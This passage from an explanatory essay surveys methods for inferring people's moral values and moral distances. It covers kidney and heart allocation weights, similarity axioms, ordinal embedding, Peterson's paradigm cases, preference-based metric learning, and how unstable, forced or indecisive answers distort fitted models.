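They then trained a policy to allocate hearts according to the average weights, and simulated it on records from 2019. It achieved 95% of the best score possible with hindsight, compared with 66% for the existing policy. But a policy that gave each heart to the patient with the most years to gain achieved 92%, so the other five weights made a modest difference to the score. They mattered more for patients from disadvantaged communities, whose transplant rate was 66.2% instead of 60.8%.

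Zilberstein and colleagues argue that asking people to choose between patients confuses the means with the ends. Their argument is persuasive if only results matter. But some of the people in the kidney interviews wanted to give lower priority to patients who had committed serious crimes, or to help those who had waited longest because they thought it was fair. None of the six outcomes measures whether the system respects such claims, so the weights can't reflect them.

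### Showing people their weights

The transplant studies started with a short list of features, but dilemmas in ordinary language don't come with one. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) used a language model to turn the description of each option into 4,096 numbers. Twenty choices are too few to determine 4,096 weights, and nobody could say what most of the weights meant.

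They therefore had a language model suggest reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and group them into ten dimensions, such as moral integrity, social harmony and privacy. They worked out how each dimension relates to the 4,096 numbers, and then needed only ten weights per person. But any reason the language model overlooks becomes an omitted feature.

In the experiment, 450 people made 20 choices about which of two actions in everyday dilemmas was "more ethical or understandable". Another 449 chose between films. About a third of each group simply made choices. The others also saw three inferences after each choice, for instance about how much they valued privacy. Some could keep or remove each inference, and the rest could change its strength on a five-level scale. The table shows how much each step improved predictions of choices left out of the fitting, in percentage points:

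| Change to the model | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| **Ten meaningful dimensions instead of ten random ones** | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| **Adding decisions to keep or remove inferences** | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| **Adding changes of strength** | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All of these improvements were statistically significant, but the small loss for films was not. The edits helped most when the model had only a few choices to learn from. As choices accumulated, the models with and without edits came to predict about equally well.

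Participants also compared two profiles of their values, one with their edits and one without, and on average preferred the edited one for both dilemmas and films. They preferred it for films even though removing inferences about films had not improved the predictions. People may like a description they helped write, so their approval is not good evidence that the weights are accurate.

Someone who removes the inference that they care about tradition may be wrong about what influences them. They may also accept that tradition influences them but think that it shouldn't, and this possibility matters more for moral judgements. In that case, the unedited weights describe how the person chooses, and the edited ones describe how they would like to choose. An investigator could find dilemmas in which the two sets of weights favour different actions, show the person both answers, and ask which one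 they stand by.

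## Measuring how far apart moral cases are

Weights fitted to a person's judgements can give two patients the same score without showing whether that person sees their claims as alike. To learn this, an investigator has to ask the person how similar the cases are. Similarity matters because people often decide a new case by comparing it with familiar ones, as judges do when they follow precedent. We can follow Aristotle's advice to treat like cases alike only if we can tell which cases are alike.

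### What a distance requires

The psychologist Amos Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, set out the axioms that any distance d must satisfy:

d(a, b) ≥ d(a, a) = 0

d(a, b) = d(b, a)

d(a, b) + d(b, c) ≥ d(a, c).

The first condition means every case is at distance zero from itself. Symmetry means the distance between two cases is the same in both directions. The triangle inequality means going from a to c by way of b is never shorter than going directly.

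These axioms allow two different cases to be at distance zero. A metric in the strict sense doesn't allow this, but a moral distance should, since two thefts that differ only in the colour of the stolen car are presumably morally the same. The axioms then require both thefts to be equally far from every other case. If someone thinks one of them is closer to fraud than the other, either the colour matters to them or they have made a mistake.

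People's judgements of similarity often violate symmetry. Tversky gave two groups of 77 Israeli students the same 21 pairs of countries in opposite orders. One group rated how similar the USSR was to Poland, for example, and the other rated how similar Poland was to the USSR. On average, the ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first. Among other students, 66 out of 69 preferred to say that North Korea is similar to China rather than that China is similar to North Korea.

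Tversky explained this by supposing that people compare lists of features and pay more attention to the features of whatever comes first. In his model,

similarity of a to b = θ × (shared features) − α × (features only a has) − β × (features only b has),

where α is larger than β. Suppose that a mayor's cover-up and the Watergate scandal share features worth 4 points. The cover-up has 1 point of features of its own, and Watergate, which people know much more about, has 5. If θ is 1, α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, the similarity of the cover-up to Watergate is 4 − 0.6 − 1 = 2.4. The similarity of Watergate to the cover-up is only 4 − 3 − 0.2 = 0.8.

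The asymmetry disappears if α and β are equal, as Tversky expected them to be when people judge how similar two things are to each other. An investigator who wants a distance should therefore ask how similar two cases are to each other, and vary the order of the cases. Tversky thought symmetry was a useful approximation in many contexts. His experiments used countries, shapes and letters, so they don't show how large the asymmetry is for moral cases.

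The triangle inequality is also doubtful. In Tversky's example, based on one by William James, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. The same can happen with moral cases. A drunk driver who injures a pedestrian resembles a carmaker that conceals faulty brakes, because both recklessly endanger people. The carmaker resembles a job applicant who hides a criminal record, because both conceal something. But the driver and the applicant have little in common. If someone rates these three differences as 2, 2 and 6, the ratings violate the triangle inequality, because 6 is greater than 2 + 2.

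Such ratings don't quite refute the inequality, because if they form only an interval scale, we can add 2 to each and get 4, 4 and 8, which satisfy it. But the example shows how violations could arise, since the person compares the first two cases in one respect and the last two in another.

### From ratings to a map

Multidimensional scaling turns a table of judged differences into a map, on which each case is a point and cases that people find similar are close together. Suppose that people rate the differences between three cases as 3, 4 and 5. In a plane, the cases form a right-angled triangle and every distance matches its rating. On a line, the two shorter distances would have to add up to the longest one, and they don't. The best compromise is to use distances of 2.33, 3.33 and 5.67, each of which is off by 0.67. A common measure of misfit is

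stress = √(sum of squared errors / sum of squared distances on the map),

which is zero for the plane and √(1.33 / 48.7), or about 0.17, for the line.

A low stress isn't always impressive, because adding dimensions can only reduce it. Researchers also often treat the ratings as an interval scale, which lets the computer add or subtract a constant before fitting the map. Subtracting 2 from each rating above gives 1, 2 and 3, which fit on a line perfectly. The right constant will make any three ratings fit on a line. Researchers therefore need more cases, and they should compare the stress with what random ratings would produce.

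Ratings are also hard to compare between people. Ellenberg and Jain (2019) point out in *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding* that one person's 2 may be another person's 4. An alternative is to ask questions of the form "Is bribery more like theft or more like lying?" People can answer these without numbers, and find them easier than comparing two unrelated pairs, such as bribery and theft with cruelty and neglect. The drawback is that there are many more possible questions. Ten cases form 45 pairs to rate, but they allow 360 questions of this kind.

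Fitting a map to such answers is called ordinal embedding. The computer starts with the cases in arbitrary positions and adds up penalties for the answers that the map contradicts or only just satisfies. It then moves the cases in small steps to reduce the total. This usually works, but it can get stuck on a map that no small step would improve, even though a better one exists.

### When the answers fix the map

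Even a complete set of answers can't determine everything about the map, because rotating it, reflecting it, shifting it or changing its overall size would leave every answer the same. With only a few cases, the map is uncertain in other ways too. Suppose A is at 0 and C is at 10 on a line, and B lies between them and is more like A than C. Then B could be anywhere between 0 and 5, and no further question about these three cases would narrow this down.

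Adding cases leaves less room for error, much as it did when people compared gaps between acts. Ellenberg and Jain prove a limit on the error for cases on a line. If about 500 cases were evenly spaced and someone answered every question correctly, any arrangement on a line that fitted the answers could be rescaled so that each case was off by at most about 2.3% of the line's length. There would be over 60 million questions, but the investigator could deduce many of the answers from others.

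In *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, Arias-Castro (2015) proved a more general result for any fixed number of dimensions. As the cases fill up a connected region of space, the answers to all the questions determine their arrangement, except for its rotation, reflection, position and size. So we can recover relative distances from answers that contain no amounts.

But the result depends on assuming the right kind of space. Ellenberg and Jain imagine a survey in which half the items are colours and half are animals. People will reliably answer that red is more like blue than like a bird, but we could move all the animals a thousand times further from the colours without changing any answer. The same could happen if half the cases in a moral survey were about lying and half about pollution. We might be able to use the answers to arrange the cases within each group, but the distance between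 the two groups on the map would mean nothing.

The space could also be curved. Coda and Arias-Castro (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling*, showed a similar result for points on a sphere, where the answers again determine the arrangement in the limit, apart from rotations and reflections. An investigator could therefore get a unique map by assuming either a flat space or a sphere, so uniqueness is no evidence that the assumption is right. The investigator should also compare how well each map predicts new answers.

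### Principles as regions of a moral space

The philosopher Martin Peterson proposed using moral distances to decide which principle applies to a case. In a 2017 book, *The Ethics of Technology*, Peterson defended five principles, concerning costs and benefits, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness. Each has at least one paradigm case, a typical example of where it applies. According to Shea's (2019) review, also titled *The Ethics of Technology*, China's internet censorship is a paradigm case for autonomy, and choosing which safety improvements to make to cars is one for costs and benefits.

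In Peterson's method, a new case falls under the principle whose paradigm is closest. This divides the moral space into Voronoi regions, each containing the points closer to one paradigm than to any other. If each principle has one paradigm, only one principle applies to each case, except on the borders, and the others get no weight. The method therefore differs sharply from adding up weighted features.

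A principle can also have several paradigms, and then the regions overlap. Suppose the cost-benefit principle has paradigms at 0 and 2 on a line, and the precautionary principle has paradigms at 6 and 10. There are four ways to choose one paradigm for each principle. A case at 4.5 is closer to the cost-benefit paradigm in two of them and to the precautionary one in the other two, so we can say each principle applies to degree one half. Peterson held that in such cases an act can be right to some degree and wrong to some degree.

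Peterson and the psychologist Steven Verheyen later tested whether people share such a space. They gave 475 engineering students ten short descriptions of ethical problems, two for each principle. They excluded those who failed attention checks, didn't understand the instructions or admitted to making little effort, which left 392. Each respondent rated all 45 pairs of cases on a seven-point scale for how similar they were "from a moral point of view", and chose a principle for each case. The 173 people in survey A chose the principles first, and the 219 in survey B rated the similarities first.

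Verheyen and Peterson averaged the ratings and fitted maps with two and three dimensions. To judge the misfit, they also fitted maps to 10,000 sets of random numbers and set a threshold three standard deviations below the average stress for these:

| | Survey A | Survey B | Random data, average | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two dimensions** | 0.155 | 0.167 | 0.235 | 0.174 |
| **Three dimensions** | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.140 | 0.092 |

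All four maps passed narrowly. The two surveys produced similar maps, so reading the definitions of the principles beforehand doesn't seem to explain the result. The two cases for each principle lay close together on the three-dimensional maps, but the cases about autonomy and fairness overlapped on the two-dimensional ones.

The average ratings had a reliability of 0.99, which means that another group of students like these would produce almost the same averages. This doesn't mean that the students agreed with each other. The average correlation between two students' ratings was only 0.29 in survey A and 0.23 in survey B. If r is this correlation and n is the number of people, the standard formula for the reliability of an average is

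n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

With 219 people and a correlation of 0.23, this gives a reliability of 0.98. We should therefore expect high reliability from a large class whose members agree only slightly. In random samples of 20 students, between 30% and 50% of the maps failed at least one of the statistical tests.

The evidence for a shared space is weaker still for the larger distances. Verheyen and Peterson repeated the analysis with only one case for each principle, and for most of the possible selections they could no longer distinguish the pattern from chance. Five cases don't provide much data, so these tests may have missed a real pattern. But the maps also represented small differences more accurately than large ones. The study gives good evidence that students on average saw the two cases in each pair as alike, but much less evidence about how far fairness is from sustainability.

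### Similar in what respect?

Peterson's critics doubted that people's answers measure the same thing. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, in an earlier review titled *The Ethics of Technology*, asked in what respect the cases were supposed to be similar. If one person compared them by their catastrophic consequences and another by their fairness, they would be using the same words for different concepts, and there would be little reason to average their ratings. Lokhorst (2018), in *Martin Peterson*, agreed and listed over a hundred virtues that people could use to compare cases.

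Verheyen and Peterson reply that the averages have a common structure. This shows that the answers aren't random, but a clear structure can emerge even when people see the cases differently. Suppose half of a class compares three cases by their consequences, and puts A and B at distance 0 from each other and both at distance 6 from C. The other half compares them by fairness, and puts B and C at distance 0 from each other and both at distance 6 from A. The average distances are 3 from A to B, 3 from B to C, and 6 from A to C. These fit perfectly on a line with B in the middle, although no student sees the cases that way. Every class with the same split would produce the same line.

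The study contains some evidence against such a clean split. Verheyen and Peterson fitted a model in which each person gives their own weight to each dimension of the shared map. In the example, each student would give one of the two dimensions no weight, but nobody in the study had a weight close to zero on any dimension. However, students who chose unintended principles tended to fit the shared map less well, and only 9% matched all ten cases with the intended principles. So the students may have shared some standards of comparison but applied them in considerably different ways.

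The investigator could test the objection more directly by asking the same people how similar the cases are in consequences, in fairness and in other specific respects. If everyone's overall ratings gave these respects roughly the same weights, averaging the ratings would make sense. If some people's ratings depended on fairness and others' on consequences, the investigator should fit a separate map for each group.

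Shrader-Frechette also objected that Peterson's descriptions left out relevant facts. The climate case, for instance, mentioned rising emissions but not that poor countries have emitted the least and will suffer the most harm. People who knew this might have chosen fairness instead of sustainability. The objection also applies to the later study, which used descriptions of the same length. A case's position on the map depends on how it is described, and one extra sentence could move it into another region.

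Lokhorst asked why there should be five principles, since four or six would divide the space just as well. The study can't settle this, because the researchers wrote two cases for each of the five. If they had added two cases about a sixth principle, such as honesty, those cases might well have formed a sixth cluster. Verheyen and Peterson accept that further cases could reveal further principles, and that the overlap between autonomy and fairness might be a reason to use only four.

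Shea thought that disagreements about which paradigm is closest bring back the need to weigh considerations against each other. In one of Peterson's earlier studies, only 41% of professional philosophers applied the sustainability principle to a climate case that Peterson regarded as a paradigm of it. Verheyen and Peterson also suggest a more modest use of the method, which is to check whether a person applies the same principle to cases that person finds similar. This check doesn't require everyone to share one map.

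### Learning a distance from preferences

People may also reveal a distance without judging similarity. If they have an ideal point, as in Seror's surveys, they should prefer whichever of two options is closer to it. Asking which of two policies is better is then like asking which is more similar to their ideal, except that the investigator doesn't know the ideal and has to infer it together with the distance.

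Consider policies that differ in how much monitoring the police may do and how much they must disclose, both on a scale from 0 to 10. Someone's ideal policy has 4 for monitoring and 7 for disclosure. Policy X has 6 and 7, and policy Y has 4 and 3. If both issues count equally, X is 2 units from the ideal and Y is 4, so the person should prefer X. But if monitoring matters much more to them, Y may be closer. For example, with a weight of 9 on monitoring and 1 on disclosure, the squared distances are 9 × 2² = 36 for X and 1 × 4² = 16 for Y.

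Features can also interact. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, give the example of a shopper whose favourite material for shoes depends on the price. They use a Mahalanobis distance, which has a weight for each feature and another for each pair of features. For the two police powers, it might be

squared distance = m² + p² − 1.5 × m × p,

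where m and p are how far a policy's monitoring and disclosure are above the ideal. Two extra units of monitoring alone give a squared distance of 4. Two extra units of both give only 4 + 4 − 6 = 2. The person therefore minds extra monitoring less if the police also disclose more.

Xu and Davenport estimated one person's ideal point and distance together. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, extended the method to many people who have different ideals but share the same distance. They started with the unrealistic assumption that people can state exactly how much closer one option is than another, in units of squared distance. With a single feature, weight w and ideal point u, the squared distance of x minus that of y is

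w × (x − u)² − w × (y − u)² = w × (x² − y²) − 2wu × (x − y).

The term w × u² has cancelled. If we treat v = −2wu as an unknown in its own right, the equation is linear. Suppose someone reports that option 1 is closer to their ideal than option 0 by 5, and that option 2 is closer than option 0 by 8. Then

w + v = −5

4w + 2v = −8.

The only solution is w = 1 and v = −6, so the ideal point is 3.

With d features, the unknowns are d(d + 1)/2 weights, which everyone shares, and d coordinates for each person's ideal point. Four features have ten weights, one for each feature and one for each of the six pairs of features. One person therefore needs to give 10 + 4 = 14 exact measurements. Ten people who share a distance need to give 10 + 40 = 50 in total, or five each. The investigator also needs at least 15 different options and must choose the pairs so that no measurement repeats information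 from the others.

Real people can't give exact measurements like these. They can only say which option they prefer, which carries much less information. In the example with one feature, preferring option 1 to option 0 shows only that the person's ideal is above 0.5. Xu and Davenport note that if people never make mistakes, such answers also can't reveal the overall size of the distances, because doubling every distance leaves all the preferences the same. Canal and colleagues prove that the estimates still approach the true values as the number of answers grows, if people's mistakes follow a known pattern and are more common on close calls. So 14 and 50 are lower limits for an ideal situation, and a survey with ordinary questions would need many more answers.

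Canal and colleagues tried their method on the preferences of 48 people for 37 colours. Each colour had three coordinates, chosen so that pairs of colours the same distance apart look about equally different. The plain distance between these coordinates predicted people's preferences markedly worse than a fitted distance, which depended mostly on lightness. Two colours can look very different and still be about equally close to what somebody likes. Similarly, a distance inferred from moral preferences may differ from people's judgements of moral similarity, so an investigator shouldn't substitute one for the other.

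The shared distance predicted slightly better than separate ones when people had answered fewer than 20 questions each. With more answers, separate distances seemed to do better, which suggests that the 48 people didn't all have quite the same distance.

### Too few answers from each person

*Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) shows that recruiting more people generally can't make up for short surveys. If each person makes no more comparisons than there are features, the answers contain no information about the shared distance, even if infinitely many people take part and give exact measurements.

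This is because each new person adds an unknown ideal point. In the example with one feature, suppose we had only the first answer, w + v = −5. A weight of 1 and an ideal of 3 would fit it, but so would a weight of 2 and an ideal of 1.75. Whatever weight we choose, some ideal point makes it fit. With four features, we would learn nothing about the distance from four exact measurements per person, even if we had a million people. Five exact measurements from each of ten people can determine it completely.

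There is an exception if the options form simple families. Imagine a baseline policy with ten features and a family of policies that differ from it in the same direction by different amounts. Because the family varies along only one dimension, two exact measurements per person can reveal how much a step in that direction matters. The investigator can then combine the results from at least 55 such families into a distance that covers all ten features. In simulations by Wang and colleagues with 80 families, asking each person for two ordinary preferences worked well, provided that enough people answered about each family. An investigator who can ask each person only a few questions should therefore show them closely related cases instead of cases that differ in every feature at random.

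Wang and colleagues used only simulated data, and Canal and colleagues used simulations and colours. Their results don't show that people have ideal points for moral questions or share a moral distance. The ideal-point model doesn't suit goods such as lives saved, where more is better, but it is more plausible for questions such as how much the police should monitor people.

### Why closer to the ideal may not be better

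People may not prefer the alternative closest to their ideal. In *The idea of justice*, Sen gives the example of a person who likes red wine best but would rather drink white wine than a mixture of the two. The person ranks the mixture last, even though it is closer to red wine than white wine is.

On a Mahalanobis distance, the midpoint between two options is never further from the ideal than both of them, whatever the weights and wherever the ideal is. The model is therefore wrong for anyone who thinks the middle one of three evenly spaced options is worse than both of the others, which makes it simple to test. For instance, someone might accept full disclosure of a police investigation or complete secrecy, but consider partial disclosure worse than either because it misleads the public.

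Sen also doubted that we need an ideal to make comparisons. The Parisians who stormed the Bastille wanted to remove a clear injustice, not to create a perfectly just world. They could recognise that injustice without knowing how far France was from perfection.

The philosopher Gerald Gaus separated the two ideas in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). In his model, each possible arrangement of society has a level of justice and a distance from the ideal, which depends on how different its institutions are. A society closer to the ideal can be less just. Suppose the ideal has a justice score of 100. A society 5 steps away might score 60, while one 2 steps away scores only 40 because it has adopted most of the ideal's institutions but lacks one that makes the others work. Moving towards the ideal would then make the first society less just for a while.

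Gaus thought that we can judge the justice of familiar arrangements better than that of distant ones. According to *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017), this means a society may face what Gaus called "The Choice" between fairly certain improvements nearby and pursuing an ideal that it knows much less about. To find out whether people face this choice by their own standards, an investigator would have to ask them separately how similar the arrangements are and how just each one is. Inferring distance from preferences would hide the conflict, because the ideal-point model assumes that an arrangement closer to the ideal is always better.

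## Detecting answers that misrepresent what people value

A metric inferred from people's answers is only as accurate as those answers. Someone may choose one patient today and the other tomorrow, or choose only because the survey requires an answer. They may care about the overall results of a policy, which questions about two patients don't cover. They may also make the same mistake every time, which is hardest to notice because their answers look consistent.

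### Unstable answers

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies of how often people change their answers. Participants saw 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second study. The researchers switched the patients' sides and the order of the features to make participants less likely to recognise the repeated pairs. They analysed the answers of 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

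In the second study, almost everyone agreed about three of the repeated pairs, and individuals departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time. Participants were divided on the other three pairs, and on average they departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. Only one pair in the first study was as divisive, and the rate for that pair was 10%.

Nobody can depart from their usual answer more than half the time, and someone who tossed a coin on all 20 occasions would do so about 41% of the time on average. If a person departs from their usual answer 14% of the time, their answers to two surveys on random occasions will differ more often than that, about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

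Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. On all three divisive pairs, people took longer when they gave their unusual answer, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1. A window also asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Answers changed most often when a person's fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, as a random-utility model predicts. This instability is harmful when an investigator asks each question once and treats the answer as settled.

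Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on only about 80% of all possible pairs, hardly more than the 73% to 75% for models of different people. But when the researchers simulated people who followed one fixed rule without error, the models still agreed on only 88%, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely. More than half of the apparent change between sessions could therefore come from the fitting.

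In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to tell real changes of mind from noise. They analysed responses from 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions, again with six repeated pairs. On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They did so least often when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other.

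The researchers sorted participants by the stability of their answers and of the models fitted to their sessions. By both measures, 147 people were stable and 153 unstable. They split participants at the median, so about half would count as unstable however steady everyone was. People with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better evidence, or they may have grown tired, which would make their earlier answers better evidence.

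People who were unstable on both measures seemed to keep changing how much each feature counted. The measure of change is weak evidence for this because it adds up the squared changes in fitted weights from session to session. It can never fall, and noisy answers make it rise even if the person's values stay the same. A model fitted to one session usually predicted these people's answers worse as time went on, which is stronger evidence because constant noise would make the predictions equally bad throughout. However, growing carelessness could also explain the decline.

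Asking the same question twice in each session helps separate the two explanations for an individual. Suppose one person's answers over five sessions are AA, AA, BB, BB, BB, and another's are AB, BA, BB, AB, AB. Both chose patient A four times out of ten, so by that measure they are equally unstable. But the first person seems to have changed their mind after the second session, while the other never settled. If the investigator fits all of the first person's answers together, the result will be a compromise between views the person held at different times. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why people changed, so researchers also need to ask for reasons.

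### Forced answers

Two patients need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) reports that people overwhelmingly choose the lighter drinker if they have to choose, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. The forced answers alone would suggest that one drink a week matters a great deal to them.

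Counting a coin flip as half a vote for each patient, or ignoring it, can misrepresent people's preferences. McElfresh and colleagues tested both methods with 15 pairs of patients. Among 60 people who had to choose a patient, 16.6% of the votes went to the less popular one. Another 62 people could also choose to flip a coin, and did so 30% of the time. Ignoring their coin flips gives the less popular patient 11.3% of the votes, and splitting them equally gives 22.7%. To match the 16.6% from the first group, the less popular patient would have to receive about 29% of the coin votes. Many people who chose the coin apparently leaned towards the more popular patient, but not strongly enough to want to decide on that basis.

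McElfresh and colleagues then compared several models of when people prefer the coin. In the simplest, the coin appeals when the patients' values are close. If d is the difference in value and λ is a threshold,

P(coin) = e^λ / (e^λ + e^d + e^(−d)).

With λ = 1, a person flips the coin 58% of the time when the patients are equal and 27% of the time when d is 2. Other models replace closeness with a different reason for not deciding. The researchers fitted them to people who had judged 40 pairs each, using half of the answers for fitting and half for testing. They left out 26 of the 132 participants because they never chose the coin. The five indecision models were the best fit for these numbers of the remaining 106 people:

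| When the person flips a coin | People |
|---|---|
| The patients' values are close | 29 |
| Both patients have a high value | 22 |
| The patients' values are far apart | 11 |
| Both patients have a low value | 8 |
| Neither patient is clearly better on every feature | 0 |

A neural network fitted another 30 people best, and the rest were closest to a standard logistic model or to random choice. It would be odd to flip a coin because one patient has a much stronger claim, and with only 20 answers per person, some of these results are probably due to chance. The "close" model typically assigned about a 43% probability to a person's actual answer, and the "both high" model about 44%. The study gives good reason to doubt that everyone flips a coin for the same reason, but it can't reliably identify a particular person's reason.

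Language models rarely express indecision. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave similar cases to models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models almost never chose to flip a coin, even when that option was reworded to say that both patients deserved the kidney or that more information was needed. In this they resemble the minority of people who never choose the coin flip. Their answers also varied much less than those of a group of people, but this comparison is a little unfair, since one person who answered the same easy question 60 times would hardly vary either.

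Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 30 answers from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more. The most accurate one predicted 66% of the answers, up from 45% before training and about as many as simple statistical models predicted. The trained models did flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Researchers who use such models in place of human respondents would therefore get a poor idea of which cases people find undecidable.

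In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) distinguish two kinds of indecision. They reread the transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews and found signs of indecision in 18 of them. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," which suggests that the choice mattered to them.

In their model, each of a person's priorities provides some evidence for one option or the other. The person is indifferent if the total evidence is small, and conflicted if the total is large but one side's lead is a small fraction of it. Suppose a total below 0.25 counts as small, and so does a lead below 25% of the total. If patient A's dependants count for 0.30 and patient B's longer wait counts for 0.25, the total is 0.55 and the lead is 0.05, so the person is conflicted. If the only difference between them is that A has one drink fewer, worth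 0.05, the person is indifferent. A standard logistic model uses only the lead, which is 0.05 in both cases, so it predicts the same answers for both.

Flanigan and Si simulated what happens when such people are forced to choose. Some tossed a coin, some followed their single most important priority, and some favoured whoever was most like themselves. The errors in the fitted weights were between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. On average, decisions based on those weights lost at most 2.6% of the difference in value between the best and worst candidates, but in the worst cases they lost between 17% and 39% of the largest possible difference. Forced answers may therefore be good enough for predicting typical decisions, but they are riskier for estimating how much each feature matters.

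The weights were much more accurate when the simulated people could report indecision. With both thresholds at 0.4, the total error in the five weights after 100 questions was 0.014, out of a possible 2. The error was 0.34 when undecided answers were discarded and 0.16 when people were forced to choose, even though they resolved their indecision exactly as the fitted model assumed. Reports of indecision help because they limit an exchange rate from both sides, while a choice limits it from only one. Also asking whether people were conflicted or indifferent hardly improved the results.

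People may choose "I can't decide" carelessly, since it is also the easiest way to get through a survey. Someone who chooses it mostly on the last few pages, or for pairs in which one patient is better in every respect, is probably avoiding effort.

### Priorities about a whole policy

Suppose a clinic has ten places on a treatment programme. For each place, it must choose between an applicant from the north of the city and one from the south. Someone thinks each district should get five places.

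If we ask this person who should get one particular place, their answer depends on who gets the other nine. If at most four of those go to the north, this one should too; otherwise it should go to the south. The other nine places can be filled in 2⁹ = 512 ways, and the northern applicant should get this place in exactly half of them. A person who doesn't know how the others will be filled therefore has no reason to prefer either applicant, and will answer like someone who doesn't care who gets in.

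Now suppose the northern applicants have always waited slightly longer, and the person gives this a tiny weight, choosing the northern applicant 52% of the time. A logistic model scores northern applicants higher by ln(0.52 / 0.48), or 0.08, and a rule that always picks the higher score gives them all ten places. This is about as far as possible from what the person wanted. Tossing a fair coin for each place would be better, but would split the places evenly only about 25% of the time.

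Flanigan and Si proved that collecting more answers of this kind can't solve the problem. They call a priority perfectly inseparable if, for every question, half of the ways to decide the other cases favour one answer and half favour the other, all by the same amount. A preference for an even split meets this condition if each additional place away from five each is equally bad. Adding such a priority to a person's values, or removing it, changes nothing in their answers except perhaps how consistent they are overall. Even if the investigator had infinitely many answers, the priority's weight could be anything from zero to just below one. In one of their examples, a person cares almost entirely about equality and very slightly about family, but the fitted model contains only family.

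Other priorities do affect the answers, but fitting a standard model to those answers produces the wrong rule. Suppose the person wants six places for the north and four for the south. The northern applicant is then the better choice in 382 of the 512 ways to fill the other nine places. The person will probably lean north on every question, and the fitted rule will again give the north all ten places.

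The proof assumes that people treat all the ways of deciding the other cases alike. In practice, they may have a particular pattern of decisions in mind. Someone who believes that southern applicants usually lose out may choose the southern applicant every time, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that this person favours the south.

The investigator can avoid this by describing the situation, including where earlier places went. If five of the first nine places have gone to the north, a person who wants an even split will give the tenth to the south, or to the north if five have gone to the south. Someone who cares only about waiting time will give the same answer both times. The investigator can also ask about whole policies, as in the heart transplant study. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities in their own words and then using comparisons to estimate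 the weights. Those words must still be turned into formulas, which is difficult because "fairness to both districts" could mean equal numbers of places or equal chances of getting one.

Chen, Williams and colleagues, in *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, built this dependence on past decisions into their questions. They asked 33 people to imagine an epidemic with too few doses of a cure, and to choose 20 times between two plans that each covered three rounds of treatment. Participants could see how many people in groups such as the elderly, caregivers and essential workers had already received the cure, and how each plan would change this. For each group, the model has a weight and a level of treatment that counts as enough:

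value = sum over groups of weight × (the lower of the share cured and the share that is enough).

For example, if caregivers have a weight of 3 up to a share of 40%, and the elderly have a weight of 2 up to 80%, the person will put caregivers first until 40% of them are cured and then switch to the elderly.

On average, caregivers came first when few people had received the cure. As more people received it, priority shifted towards the elderly and towards people who had followed public health advice. The sample was too small to establish statistical significance. With positive weights, Chen and colleagues' formula always makes further treatment of a group less valuable as more of its members are cured. They reported this pattern as a finding and thought it matched intuition, but the participants' written reasons are better evidence, and these generally matched the fitted priorities.

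### Values confused with error

Suppose that someone always gives the kidney to the patient who would gain more years of life. We naturally conclude that they value years of life, but other explanations fit equally well:

| What the person values | How they act on it |
|---|---|
| More years of life | They choose the best option |
| Fewer years of life | They always choose the worst option by mistake |
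| Nothing | They follow a habit |

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that this problem is completely general. For any behaviour and any set of values, some planner (the paper's term for whatever turns a person's values into actions) would produce that behaviour from those values. Observing more behaviour doesn't help, because these combinations of values and planner all predict the same choices in every situation.

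Choosing the simplest explanation of people's choices doesn't reliably identify what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the values and the planner, as in the second row of the table, makes the program hardly any longer. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One, like Nozick's gimmicky function, assigns 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, which makes every choice perfect. A realistic explanation is longer because it has to describe people's biases, forgetfulness and limited attention. This argument doesn't hold for every programming language, since someone could invent one in which the realistic explanation is short.

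We therefore need assumptions about how people make mistakes, and behaviour alone can't justify those assumptions. The most common one is that people choose what they consider better more often than what they consider worse. The random-utility models in earlier sections depend on this assumption, which rules out someone always choosing the option they consider worst. But it gives the wrong answer when people repeatedly make the same mistake, because the model then treats the mistake as something they value.

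A second approach is to describe the mistake and estimate it together with the values. Suppose a person choosing who gets a kidney picks patient A 70% of the time when A appears on the left of the screen, and 40% of the time when A appears on the right. The log odds of picking A are 0.85 and −0.41. Their average, 0.22, measures the preference for A, and half the difference between them, 0.63, measures the pull of the left side. Without that pull, the person would pick A about 55% of the time. This calculation has to assume that nobody deserves a kidney for being on the left, because the choices alone can't rule out that the person sincerely thinks so.

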